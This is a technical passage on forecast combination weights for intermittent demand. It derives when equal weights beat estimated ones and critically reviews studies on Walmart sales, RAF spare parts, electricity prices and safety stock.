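$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{D}, \qquad D = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

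D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, since actual demand cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. With $V^*$ for the error variance at the best weight, the variance at any other weight is

$$V(w) = V^* + (w - w^*)^2 D, \qquad V^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{D}.$$

A wrong weight therefore adds little error if it is close to the best weight or if the forecasts are similar. In the airline data, the best weight on exponential smoothing, computed with hindsight, is 0.47. Using it instead of 0.5 would have lowered the mean squared error from 150.0 to 149.9.

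If the error variances are 1 and 1.2 and the correlation is 0.8, D is 0.447 and the best weight on the first forecast is 0.72. That weight gives an error variance of 0.966, which is 2.3% lower than the 0.988 from equal weights.

### The cost of estimating the weight

A forecaster has to estimate the weight from n past pairs of errors. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to the error in this estimate. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derived its effect. If the estimate $\hat{w}$ is centred on $w^*$ and independent of the new forecasts, the error variance of the combination rises to

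$$V^* + \text{var}(\hat{w})\,D.$$

If the weight and the forecasts are estimated from the same data, the combination can also be biased even when neither forecast is. The bias was negligible in the simulations.

The combined error is $e_2 - w(e_2 - e_1)$, so $w$ is the slope in a regression of $e_2$ on $e_2 - e_1$. The residual variance is $V^*$ and the variance of the regressor is $D$, so with independent errors var($\hat{w}$) is about $V^*/(nD)$. Estimating the weight therefore increases the variance of the combined error by about $D\,\text{var}(\hat{w}) = V^*/n$.

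Equal weights have a cost too, $(w^* - \tfrac12)^2 D$, because they miss the best weight. They win when the standard error of $\hat{w}$ is larger than the distance from $w^*$ to ½. The break-even number of errors is

$$n = \frac{V^*}{(w^*-\tfrac12)^2 D} = \frac{4\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)^2}.$$

In the example, this is 0.966 divided by 0.0224, or about 43. The number is very sensitive to how much the two methods differ in accuracy:

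| Second method's error variance (first = 1) | Break-even, correlation 0.5 | Break-even, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1,260 | 605 |
| 1.1 | 330 | 158 |
| 1.2 | 90 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 9 |

Smith and Wallis also support a common recommendation to ignore the correlation between errors when estimating weights. The weight on the first forecast is then $\sigma_2^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, which is 0.55 in the example. This weight is further from the best one but much easier to estimate, because the two sample variances tend to rise and fall together. The next table gives the expected error variance of each choice when the forecaster has 28 days of errors (the forecast horizon in the Walmart data) or 1,085 days (about three years).

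| Weights | Weights known exactly | Estimated from 28 days | Estimated from 1,085 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| Ignoring correlation | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Full formula | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.967 |

With 28 days of data, the full formula does no better than the first forecast alone. The standard error of the weight is 0.28, so an estimate of 0.3 or 1.2 would not be surprising. With 1,085 days, the standard error is 0.04, and the forecaster gets 96% of the possible gain over equal weights.

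Claeskens and colleagues' simulations agree closely with this approximation. They used 30 observations, which gave 28 pairs of errors. In one setting the two forecasts were equally accurate, so the best weight was exactly ½. Estimating the weight with the full formula raised the error variance from 1.032 to 1.067, or 3.5%, and the approximation gives 1/28, or 3.6%. Estimating the weight with a simpler formula that ignores the correlation raised the variance by only 0.2%. In 13 other settings, most with unequal accuracy, the full formula beat equal weights in six, once by a negligible margin, and the simpler formula beat them in ten. The largest gains were 16% for the full formula and 14% for the simpler one, in a setting where one forecast was much better than the other.

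### More methods and fewer sales

With N methods there are N − 1 weights to estimate, and estimating them adds about $(N-1)V^*/n$ to the error variance. The possible gain can rise too, but often more slowly. Suppose the forecaster has four methods, two with error variance 1 and two with 1.2, and every pair of errors has correlation 0.8. The best weights reduce the error variance by 0.036 relative to equal weights, compared with 0.022 for two methods, but there are three weights to estimate instead of one, and the break-even rises from 43 errors to 76. With ten methods, five of each kind, it is about 100.

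Sparse demand raises the threshold much further. For the part that sells 10 units with a 0.1 chance each month, even a perfect forecast of the mean has an error variance of 9. Suppose one method is perfect and the other, though unbiased, typically misses the mean by 0.4 units. The best weight on the perfect method is 1, but equal weights raise the error variance only from 9 to 9.04. Estimating the weight from n months of data adds about 9/n, so estimated weights need 225 months, almost 19 years, to beat equal ones. Restricting the weight to between 0 and 1 prevents the worst estimates and lowers the figure to roughly 60 months, but the gain over equal weights is still at most 0.4%.

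Ignoring the correlation would make little difference for this part. The error variances are 9 and 9.16, so the simpler formula gives a weight of 0.504.

The break-even also assumes independent errors, but 60 months of forecasts contain only six separate nine-month totals. At a high quantile such as τ = 0.95, demand should exceed a correct forecast on about 1.4 of 28 days, so one or two days largely determine which method looks best. Over 1,085 days, demand should exceed the forecast on about 54.

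A planner with thousands of parts could fit one set of weights to all of them. This provides many more forecast errors for estimating the weights, though some may not be independent. It also gives a part that is going out of use the same weights as one that sells steadily.

### What newer theory adds

The variance formulas apply to squared error, but Krüger gives a similar result for the linear pool under kernel scores, the family that includes the Brier score. If all methods have the same expected score, the best fixed weights maximise the expected disagreement between the methods. These weights are always equal for two methods, and they are equal for more than two if every pair disagrees by the same amount on average. Equal weights are therefore a sensible starting point when a planner has no good evidence that one method is better.

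*Forecast combinations* describes work by Elliott that bounds how much the best weights can gain over equal ones. The gains are often too small to offset the error from estimating the weights.

A different problem is that the usual tests can rarely tell two sets of weights apart, according to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023). In one simulation, where the best weight was 0.25, the test compared equal weights with estimated ones, using half of each sample for fitting and half for testing. The test detected the inferiority of equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000.

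In the worked example, the gain from the best weight is 0.022, but the difference between the two squared errors in a single period has a standard deviation of about 0.30. Even a forecaster who knew the best weight exactly would therefore need about 470 test periods for a 50% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Estimated weights become worthwhile after about 43 errors, but demonstrating this takes about ten times as many, so a study that finds no significant difference has not shown that equal weights are just as good.

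Frazier and colleagues attribute the test's weakness to the usual practice of fitting each model first and the weights afterwards. They recommend estimating the models' parameters and the weights together where possible, so that the parameters are chosen to make the combination accurate. For spare parts, this would mean fitting the smoothing constants of TSB and SBA together with the weight on each method. Their proof that this improves accuracy applies to large samples, and a few years of sparse sales is a small sample.

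Liu and Vasnev found that estimated weights can also do badly because the combined forecast is often wrong in the same direction several times in a row. In the airline data, the correlation between successive errors was about 0.54. Adding half of the latest error to the next forecast cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than combining had achieved. A similar correction made poorly performing optimal weights competitive on economists' forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. The correction would also work badly for a part that sells at random, because the forecast would jump after each sale by almost half the sale's size.

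### The strongest case for estimated weights

*Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (Girolimetto, 2026) combines forecasts from different methods and aggregation levels in a single step, using hourly electricity prices in Germany and Spain from 2021 to 2024. The four models were a linear regression, a group of neural networks, boosted decision trees (XGB) and a large pretrained model (MITRA). Each made forecasts at eight levels, from one hour to a full day. This gave 60 forecasts per model per day, or 240 base forecasts to combine. The method extends minimum-trace reconciliation to several models and uses 1,085 days to estimate W, the covariance matrix of all 240 errors.

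The table gives the mean absolute error of the hourly forecasts.

| Forecast | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the four models | 21.87 | 15.41 |
| Simple average, then reconciled | 21.13 | 15.13 |
| Best single model, reconciled | 21.08 | 15.88 |
| Joint combination, restricted W | 20.49 | 15.04 |
| Joint combination, full W | 22.14 | 16.15 |

With a restricted W, the joint combination was 3.0% more accurate than the reconciled simple average in Germany and 0.6% more accurate in Spain. With a full W, it was worse than a plain simple average in both countries.

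The restriction treats the errors of different models as uncorrelated, while keeping the correlations between each model's own errors at different hours and levels. This cuts the number of variances and covariances to estimate from 28,920 to 7,320. It also gives the combination a simple form. Let $\tilde{b}_q$ be the reconciled hourly forecasts of model $q$ and $P_q$ the inverse of their estimated error covariance matrix. The combined hourly forecasts are

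$$\Big(\sum_q P_q\Big)^{-1}\sum_q P_q\,\tilde{b}_q.$$

This is the matrix version of weighting each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. The best result for estimated weights therefore came from ignoring the correlation between methods, an approach Smith and Wallis support.

Girolimetto also tried ignoring the correlations across hours and levels, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of correlation:

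| Correlations between models | Correlations across levels | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Ignored | 21.28 | 15.36 |
| Ignored | Estimated | 20.49 | 15.04 |
| Estimated | Ignored | 22.30 | 16.76 |
| Estimated | Estimated | 22.14 | 16.15 |

Accuracy always improved when correlations across levels were estimated and always worsened when correlations between models were. The number of parameters cannot fully explain this, because the version in the third row has only 600. It combines four forecasts at each node, so it estimates three free weights per node from 1,085 days. By the formula above, sampling error should raise the error variance by only about 0.3%, but adding the correlations between models raised the absolute error by 5% in Germany and 9% in Spain.

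A more likely cause is that the estimated errors were misleading, because they came from the same days that the models were fitted to. A flexible model can fit past prices much better than it predicts new ones. Correlations between models make this worse, because the best weights for similar forecasts can be large and opposite in sign. Claeskens and colleagues show that the best weights for two forecasts both lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. For error variances of 1 and 1.2, that limit is 0.91. At a correlation of 0.95, the best weights are 1.34 and −0.34, so any misjudgement of the two models is greatly magnified. Girolimetto suggests that future work use errors from days outside the fitting sample.

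The difference between the two countries fits the break-even formula. In Germany, the worst model's hourly error was 26% higher than the best model's, so unequal weights could reduce error substantially. In Spain, it was only 5% higher, and the reconciled simple average had a lower root mean squared error than the joint combination at all eight levels (22.25 versus 22.36 for hourly forecasts).

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the joint combination also reconciles each model's forecasts using that model's own covariance matrix, whereas the simple average is reconciled only after averaging. The study does not include an equally weighted average of separately reconciled forecasts, which would have shown how much the estimated weights contributed.

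These were point forecasts of a series that changes every hour, and each day produced a complete set of errors. For four methods on an RAF part, the restricted matrix would have 1,624 entries to estimate from seven annual sets of errors.

### Checks before using estimated weights

A planner can check how stable the weights are by estimating them separately on the two halves of the history. Half the gap between the two estimates is a rough standard error for the weight from the full history. Because noise tends to push an estimate away from ½, the planner should prefer the estimated weight only if it is at least 1.4 standard errors from ½. If the halves give 0.95 and 0.45, the weight is about 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.25. That is only 0.8 standard errors from ½, so equal weights are the better choice. The two halves must not overlap, since overlapping windows share errors and make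 the weights look steadier than they are.

If the weights drift steadily in one direction, the relative accuracy of the methods may really be changing. A shorter window would follow the change faster but leave fewer errors for estimating the weights.

The planner can also choose weights between the equal and estimated ones. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), a paper on forecasts of stock returns, describes equal and optimal weights as polar cases. Going halfway from equal weights to the estimated ones halves each weight's distance from ½ and cuts its variance to a quarter. In the two-forecast example with 28 errors, this gives an expected error variance of 0.980, compared with 0.988 for equal weights and 1.000 for the fully estimated weights. The number of errors needed to match equal weights falls from 43 to 14.

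Diebold and Shin do this with a penalty. In one version, the forecaster chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_t \Big(y_t - \sum_i w_i f_{i,t}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \Big(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^2,$$

where $f_{i,t}$ is method $i$'s forecast for period $t$. With λ at zero the weights are fully estimated, and as λ grows they approach equality. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) proposes penalising the weights in reconciliation directly as well. The planner still has to choose λ, and with a short history a fixed compromise may be safer than one fitted to the data.

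In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) instead add the simple average to the candidate forecasts. A weighting scheme can then shift weight to it when the data do not support a more complicated combination.

Weights can also be constrained to be non-negative. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1 has the same effect as shrinking the covariance matrix. The linear pool already has this restriction, which *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* imposes so that the result is a valid probability distribution.

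Finally, Girolimetto checked for redundant methods by removing each model in turn. Without XGB, the joint combination in Germany improved from 20.49 to 20.36 for hourly prices and from 15.28 to 14.94 for daily ones. Removing the linear regression made the hourly forecasts slightly worse, even though it was the least accurate model, so individual accuracy is a poor guide to which method to drop.

For spare parts, a planner should look for redundancy by comparing the forecasts rather than their errors. All methods miss the same rare sales, so their errors are almost perfectly correlated even when their forecasts differ. In the example with one perfect method, the correlation is 0.99. Croston's method and SBA are redundant if they use the same smoothing constants, because SBA is Croston's forecast multiplied by a constant. A simple average of those two and TSB therefore gives two thirds of the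 weight to a single estimate of demand.

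## Results for quantile accuracy and stock cost

Most tests of combination weights use squared error and series that are rarely zero. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test on intermittent demand. They combined nine forecasting methods for daily Walmart sales, treating each product in each store as a separate item. They then compared equal weights with six kinds of estimated weights on forecast scores and stock cost.

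### Nine methods on Walmart sales

Wang and colleagues fitted seven of the methods to one item at a time: Poisson and negative binomial models with a changing mean, the WSS and VZ bootstraps, ETS, ARIMA and a quantile regression. They fitted the other two, LightGBM (boosted decision trees) and LSTM (a neural network), to all items at once and included prices and calendar events. After fitting the methods on earlier sales, they used 28 days to estimate each item's weights and the next 28 days to test them.

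Every combination is a linear pool. The weights are equal, based on each method's past log score, or chosen to optimise one of five measures over the 28 fitting days: the log score, a version of it that concentrates on the upper tail, the Brier score, the DRPS or the stock cost. The table also includes three of the single methods. Stock cost is the total for all items divided by total sales, where each leftover unit costs 1 and each unit short costs 4, 9 or 19.

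| Forecast | Log score | DRPS | Brier score | Cost, ratio 4 | Cost, ratio 9 | Cost, ratio 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.706 | 1.124 | −0.420 | 1.522 | 2.168 | 2.863 |
| Weights from past log score | 1.713 | 1.140 | −0.418 | 1.536 | 2.205 | 2.912 |
| Fitted to log score | 1.787 | 1.129 | −0.416 | 1.534 | 2.178 | 2.860 |
| Fitted to upper tail | 1.790 | 1.135 | −0.405 | 1.675 | 2.464 | 3.266 |
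| Fitted to Brier score | 1.754 | 1.128 | −0.415 | 1.540 | 2.193 | 2.896 |
| Fitted to DRPS | 1.800 | 1.014 | −0.400 | 1.550 | 2.194 | 2.909 |
| Fitted to cost | 1.891 to 2.209 | 1.115 to 1.133 | −0.418 to −0.416 | 1.517 | 2.146 | 2.826 |
| ETS | 8.395 | 1.034 | −0.394 | 1.556 | 2.174 | 2.891 |
| ARIMA | 8.444 | 1.027 | −0.391 | 1.589 | 2.222 | 2.956 |
| Poisson | 7.434 | 1.140 | −0.409 | 1.551 | 2.260 | 3.112 |

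The simple average had the best log and Brier scores, beating even the weights fitted to those scores. With eight free weights per item and only 28 days of data, this is the usual result of estimation error.

The DRPS is the exception, since weights fitted to it lowered it by 10% relative to the simple average. ETS and ARIMA each had a DRPS of about 1.03, which was better than the simple average's, while the other seven methods ranged from 1.14 to 1.35. When methods differ this much, 28 days can be enough to tell them apart.

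The very large gap in log score between the pool and the single methods is less informative. Wang and colleagues' distributions stop at each method's 99% quantile, so one day of demand above that quantile can make a single method's log score extremely poor. The pool avoids this penalty if any of the nine methods' distributions covers that day's demand.

On cost, the simple average was 7% to 8% cheaper than the average of the nine methods. Compared with the best single method, it saved 1.9%, 0.3% and 1.0% at the three ratios. Weights fitted to cost saved a further 0.3%, 1.0% and 1.3%. (The paper's text ranks the simple average second at every ratio and ETS first among the single methods. By its own figures, weights fitted to the log score were slightly cheaper at ratio 19, and Poisson beat ETS at ratio 4.)

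These differences come from a single test window, and the paper gives no standard errors for them. Fast-selling items count for more because the costs are summed before dividing by sales. The rankings held across the four demand classes, including the 21,111 items classed as intermittent.

Wang and colleagues left out 1,587 of the 30,490 items because they sold nothing during the 28 fitting days. They worried that fitted weights would favour whichever methods forecast close to zero and then fail if sales resumed. Leaving these items out probably helps the estimated weights. A planner still has to forecast these items, but could use equal weights for them. The problem would be far more common with aircraft parts, since the average RAF part has about a 52% chance of no demand in six months.

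The simulated shop also has no lead time and carries no unsold stock over to the next day, so the costs test only daily quantiles.

### Why a better score can cost more

Weights fitted to the DRPS had a DRPS 10% below the simple average's, but their stock cost was 1.2% to 1.8% higher. The two results are compatible because the DRPS covers every quantile:

$$\text{DRPS} = 2\int_0^1 L_\tau\big(q(\tau), y\big)\,d\tau$$

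The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average pinball loss over all values of τ, whereas the stock cost depends on the loss at a single value of τ. The improvement in CRPS was presumably at quantiles lower than the 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 that set the stock.

An item with four possible levels of demand shows how this happens. Forecast A is almost right at every level, and forecast B badly underestimates the chance of no demand.

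| | Actual | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 0 units | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chance of 1 unit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Chance of 2 units | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Chance of 6 units | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Expected DRPS | | 0.826 | 0.872 |
| Stock at τ = 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Expected cost at ratio 9 | 4.92 | 5.72 | 4.92 |

A also has better log and Brier scores than B, but it costs 16% more. Its probability of demand being at most 2 units is 0.91, while the true probability is 0.88, and this small error lowers the 0.9 quantile from 6 units to 2. B's errors are much larger, but they all lie below τ = 0.9, where they don't affect the stock.

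Conversely, a forecast can improve without changing the cost, because the stock changes only when a cumulative probability crosses τ. The cost therefore jumps as the weights change, and a small adjustment often leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues had to use particle swarm optimisation, which tries many sets of weights and moves towards the best ones found so far.

The weights fitted to the upper-tail score had the highest stock cost of any combination. At ratio 9 they cost 14% more than equal weights. Demand should exceed a correct 90% quantile on only about three of the 28 fitting days, so there was little tail data for estimating the weights. The definition of the tail may also be at fault, because the tail starts at the forecast's own 90% quantile. If that boundary moves with the weights, a forecast that is far too wide can score well because every observation falls below the boundary.

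Good calibration did not guarantee low cost either. LightGBM was among the three best-calibrated single methods, but it had the second-highest cost of the single methods at every ratio, after WSS. Wang and colleagues checked calibration over all items together, so forecasts that were too high for some items and too low for others could balance out.

### Fitting to scores and cost together

Wang, Kang and Petropoulos later worked with Spiliotis to look for weights that do well on several measures at once. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* pools four methods: Poisson, negative binomial, WSS and VZ. One version of the weights is chosen for low DRPS and low cost, and the other for low DRPS, little leftover stock and few units short.

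A genetic algorithm searches for the Pareto set, the weights that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. The forecaster then rescales each goal and picks the weights whose results are closest to the best value on every goal. The comparisons are equal weights, weights fitted to cost alone and weights fitted to the DRPS alone.

This study used the same 28,903 Walmart items and final 28 days as the earlier one, so its Walmart results are not independent evidence. It also used all 5,000 RAF parts, with 72 months for fitting the methods, six for fitting the weights and six for testing. Judging by their size, the costs below are totals per item over the test window.

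| Forecast | Walmart, ratio 4 | Walmart, ratio 9 | Walmart, ratio 19 | RAF, ratio 4 | RAF, ratio 9 | RAF, ratio 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 64.6 | 93.9 | 129.1 | 37.8 | 72.1 | 135.1 |
| Negative binomial | 67.1 | 97.5 | 132.4 | 31.5 | 70.9 | 136.8 |
| WSS | 73.5 | 104.7 | 139.7 | 30.8 | 73.5 | 137.6 |
| VZ | 70.3 | 100.5 | 132.5 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 161.3 |
| Simple average | 65.6 | 93.9 | 124.5 | 35.5 | 73.1 | 132.7 |
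| Fitted to DRPS | 65.5 | 93.9 | 124.9 | 36.2 | 73.8 | 132.5 |
| Fitted to cost | 65.2 | 92.3 | 121.6 | 32.2 | 72.4 | 135.9 |
| Fitted to DRPS and cost | 65.4 | 92.4 | 122.3 | 33.9 | 72.7 | 134.4 |
| Fitted to DRPS, leftovers and shortages | 65.8 | 92.5 | 121.9 | 34.1 | 72.5 | 134.2 |

On the Walmart items, weights fitted to cost alone gave costs 0.7% to 2.4% lower than equal weights, but forecast the rest of the distribution less accurately. At ratio 19, their DRPS was 1.751, against 1.186 for equal weights. Adding DRPS as a second goal lowered it to 1.135 and raised the cost by only 0.5%.

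The saving at ratio 19 came from holding less stock. Compared with equal weights, the weights fitted to cost reduced unsold stock by 15% but increased the number of units short by a third. The saving therefore depends on the assumed cost of a shortage, which few shops know to within 20%. It is 2.4% at the assumed cost, 4.3% if a shortage costs 20% less, and 0.6% if it costs 20% more.

The first two ratios are poor tests on the RAF parts because the correct monthly quantile is usually zero for τ up to about 0.9. At ratio 4, WSS had the lowest cost because it held almost no stock, and shortages made up 99% of that cost. The simple average cost 15% more there because a single method with a longer tail can raise the pooled quantile above zero.

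At ratio 19, equal weights had a lower cost than every individual method, the weights fitted to cost and both multi-goal versions. Only the weights fitted to the DRPS did better, costing 0.1% less than equal weights and 2.5% less than the weights fitted to cost. Over six months, demand should exceed a correct 95% quantile about 0.3 times per part, so the cost in the fitting window gives very little information about the weights. When a part sells nothing in those months, any weights that give a stock of zero have the same cost. The DRPS uses the whole distribution in every month, which makes it the more useful target for sparse parts even when the aim is to reduce cost.

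Even this result is fragile, because a few parts could determine the ranking. At ratio 19, a single shortage of 1,330 units, the size of the largest RAF order, would add about 5 to the average cost per part, three times the gap between equal weights and the two-goal weights.

The paper concludes that multi-goal weights give more balanced results than simple averaging, based on average ranks over the DRPS, cost, leftovers and shortages. On the Walmart data, the two-goal weights had average ranks of 3.25, 3.75 and 4 at the three ratios, against 4.5, 5 and 4.5 for equal weights. Poisson alone did better than both at ratio 4, with an average rank of 2.5. For the RAF parts at ratio 19, the two-goal weights ranked slightly behind equal weights (4.25 against 4), and the weights fitted to the DRPS ranked first with 3. Average ranks ignore the size of each difference, and three of the four measures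 overlap, since cost is calculated from leftovers and shortages. The claim holds for Walmart at the two higher ratios but is weak for the RAF parts.

Research on electricity supports mixing the two goals. In *Decision-focused linear pooling for probabilistic forecast combination*, Stratigakos, Pineda and Morales chose pool weights for trading solar power and for scheduling a grid with wind power. Fitting the weights to a forecast score did not always improve decisions, but fitting them to a mixture of the score and the cost of the resulting decisions consistently did. A planner can also apply this idea before combining forecasts. In *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019) chose the parameters of the forecasting models with a function that balances meeting demand against holding too much stock.

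### Weights learned from thousands of series

Estimated weights give their strongest results on intermittent demand when they are estimated from many items together. Li, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, trained one model on all the series in a data set to predict which methods suit which kinds of series. They used the 5,000 RAF parts and all 30,490 Walmart items.

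Their pool has 12 methods, including Croston's method, SBA, TSB, ADIDA, IMAPA, ETS and two that repeat past values. Each method's quantiles come from its past errors, and the combination is a weighted average of these quantiles, with separate weights for each τ.

They describe each series in one of two ways. The first uses nine features, such as the share of zeros, the variability of demand and the length of the current run of zeros. The second uses the squared difference between each pair of the methods' forecasts, 66 numbers in all. Boosted decision trees turn either description into weights by minimising

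$$\sum_n \sum_i w_i(x_n)\,L_{n,i},$$

where $x_n$ is the description of series $n$ and $L_{n,i}$ is the past loss of method $i$ on it. Because the pinball loss is convex, this sum can't be lower than the loss of the combined quantiles. It also gives no credit for errors that cancel, so the procedure is closer to choosing the best method for each series than to finding the best mixture.

The table gives the scaled pinball loss for single months up to a year ahead and single days up to 28 days ahead.

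| Forecast | RAF, τ = 0.75 | RAF, τ = 0.975 | RAF, τ = 0.995 | Walmart, τ = 0.75 | Walmart, τ = 0.975 | Walmart, τ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 1.395 | 0.455 | 0.183 | 1.078 | 0.329 | 0.090 |
| Croston's method | 0.404 | 0.348 | 0.192 | 0.580 | 0.171 | 0.053 |
| ADIDA | 0.583 | 0.405 | 0.343 | 0.568 | 0.292 | 0.199 |
| IMAPA | 0.404 | 0.367 | 0.217 | 0.561 | 0.170 | 0.056 |
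| Simple average | 0.629 | 0.347 | 0.198 | 0.569 | 0.168 | 0.057 |
| Median | 0.532 | 0.345 | 0.199 | 0.556 | 0.171 | 0.056 |
| Weights from nine features | 0.402 | 0.340 | 0.182 | 0.516 | 0.150 | 0.046 |
| Weights from forecast differences | 0.400 | 0.341 | 0.184 | 0.511 | 0.146 | 0.045 |

On the Walmart data, weights based on forecast differences cut the loss of the simple average by 10% at τ = 0.75, 13% at τ = 0.975 and 21% at τ = 0.995, and they beat every individual method. These gains are much larger than those Wang and colleagues found with weights fitted item by item, though the two studies combine different methods.

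The RAF gains are less impressive than they look, because the simple average did badly at τ = 0.75 by giving equal weight to methods that should not have been in the pool at that quantile. Croston's method alone scored 0.404, almost as low as the learned weights. At τ = 0.975, where the correct quantile is more often above zero, learned weights beat equal ones by 2%. A planner who dropped the weakest methods and averaged the rest might get much of the benefit, but Li and colleagues do not report this for quantiles.

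Li and colleagues did try removing the worst methods before learning the weights for point forecasts. This raised the 12-month error on the RAF parts from 0.562 to 0.600 with the nine features. They conclude that even poor methods, such as repeating the last value, contribute to the combination.

The result may instead come from their error measure, which takes the square root of each part's mean squared error and then averages over parts. A part has about a 72% chance of selling nothing in three months, in which case the ideal forecast is zero, and repeating the last value usually gives zero. Averaging root errors over such short windows favours forecasts close to zero, much as absolute error does. This would also explain why the features cut the simple average's error by 24% at three months but only 9% at twelve. The pinball results do not have this flaw.

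Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure stock cost. Their most useful features describe recent sales, especially how long the current run of zeros has lasted. That makes sense for a planner who has to decide whether a part is going out of use, and fixed weights don't use this information.

*The M5 uncertainty competition* describes the contest behind the Walmart data, in which entrants forecast nine quantiles, from 0.005 to 0.995, for 42,840 series of individual items and their totals. At the item level, Li and colleagues list the winner's losses as 0.509, 0.151 and 0.048 at the three quantiles in the table, close to the losses from their own weights. The comparison is not like-for-like because the winner was also aiming for accuracy on the totals.

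*GoodsForecast second-place solution in M5 Uncertainty track* (Mamonov, Golubyatnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry that combined a histogram of past sales, a trend method and a machine learning model that captured outside factors. Its second place supports combining very different methods, but contest entries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the weights.

*Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, which uses the same data, recommends different methods for different quantiles. Li and colleagues' table shows why, since repeating the last value is by far the worst RAF forecast at τ = 0.75 but beats Croston's method and nearly matches the learned weights at τ = 0.995. Weights chosen from a score for the whole distribution can't vary by quantile.

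The results for the Covid forecasts described earlier were also mixed. Fitting the amount of exterior trimming helped slightly, but the more flexible beta-transformed pool beat equal weights only on the national series.

### Safety stock over a lead time

The studies discussed so far score forecasts for single days or months. *Quantile forecast optimal combination to enhance safety stock estimation* (Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes, 2018) tests quantiles of total demand over lead times of one and four weeks. Its data cover 229 household and personal care products from a British manufacturer, with 173 weeks of sales each. These products are fast-moving, so the results apply to intermittent demand only by analogy.

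Trapero and colleagues used exponential smoothing for the point forecast and two methods for the safety stock, the amount held above that forecast. The first was kernel density estimation from past errors. The second was GARCH, which assumes a normal distribution and models how the size of errors changes over time, since large errors tend to follow large ones. They combined the two safety stocks in two ways, with equal weights and with weights that minimise past pinball loss.

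For one-week lead times, the fitted weights had the lowest loss at all four service targets (85%, 90%, 95% and 99%). For four weeks, they had the lowest loss at every target except 99%, where GARCH alone was better. The fitted weights could adapt to differences in the errors across products and lead times. Tests rejected a normal error distribution for 86% of products at one week and 70% at four. Changing error size affected 30% of products at one week and 99% at four. Kernel estimation therefore suits the short lead time better, and GARCH suits the long one better.

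A simulation gives a rough idea of how large the effects are. It uses autocorrelated demand, skewed shocks and a four-week lead time, and fits the weights on 125 periods.

| Safety stock | τ = 0.85 | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | 11.65 | 9.29 | 6.31 | 2.93 |
| GARCH | 10.15 | 7.68 | 4.70 | 1.51 |
| Equal weights | 10.56 | 8.00 | 4.94 | 1.75 |
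| Fitted weights | 10.08 | 7.56 | 4.63 | 1.62 |

(The printed table appears to swap the headings for 0.90 and 0.95.)

Fitted weights beat equal weights by 5% to 7%, but they beat GARCH alone by less than 2% and did worse than GARCH at the 99% quantile. Each real product had only about 43 weeks of data for fitting the weights, and over that many weeks demand should exceed a correct 99% quantile less than once on average.

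Trapero and colleagues did not require the fitted weights to sum to 1, so part of the gain may come from rescaling the safety stock rather than from giving one method more weight than the other. If both methods set the safety stock 10% too low, fitted weights that sum to about 1.1 can correct it, but equal weights can't because they sum to 1. A fairer comparison would have rescaled the equally weighted safety stock by a single fitted factor.

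In *Distributions of forecasting errors of forecast combinations*, Barrow and Kourentzes (2016) used the same 229 products to study how much safety stock is required when using point forecasts. They combined six forecasts, including ETS, ARIMA and MAPA, in 13 ways. They fitted everything on 104 weeks and tested it on the remaining 69. The table gives the safety stock for a 95% service target one week ahead, relative to average sales. The first column assumes normal errors, the second uses the actual distribution of past errors, and the third shows the safety stock the test weeks required.

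| Forecast | Normal formula | Past errors | Test weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| ARIMA | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| MAPA | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Simple average | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Median | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Fitted weights between 0 and 1 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

The fitted weights in the last row needed the least safety stock on past data but more than the simple average in the test weeks. A planner who set safety stock from the fitted weights' past errors would have held 1.07 when 1.17 was needed. The normal formula was further off than past errors for every method.

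The median was slightly better than the simple average, apparently because ARIMA's worst forecasts affected it less. In the one-week accuracy results, ARIMA's root mean squared error was 1.446, compared with 0.677 for ETS, evidently because a few of ARIMA's forecasts were badly wrong. The simple average, which gives those forecasts a sixth of the weight, had an error of 0.697. The median's error was 0.661, lower than any single method's. MAPA, which averages over aggregation levels instead of methods, came close to the median on both error and safety stock.

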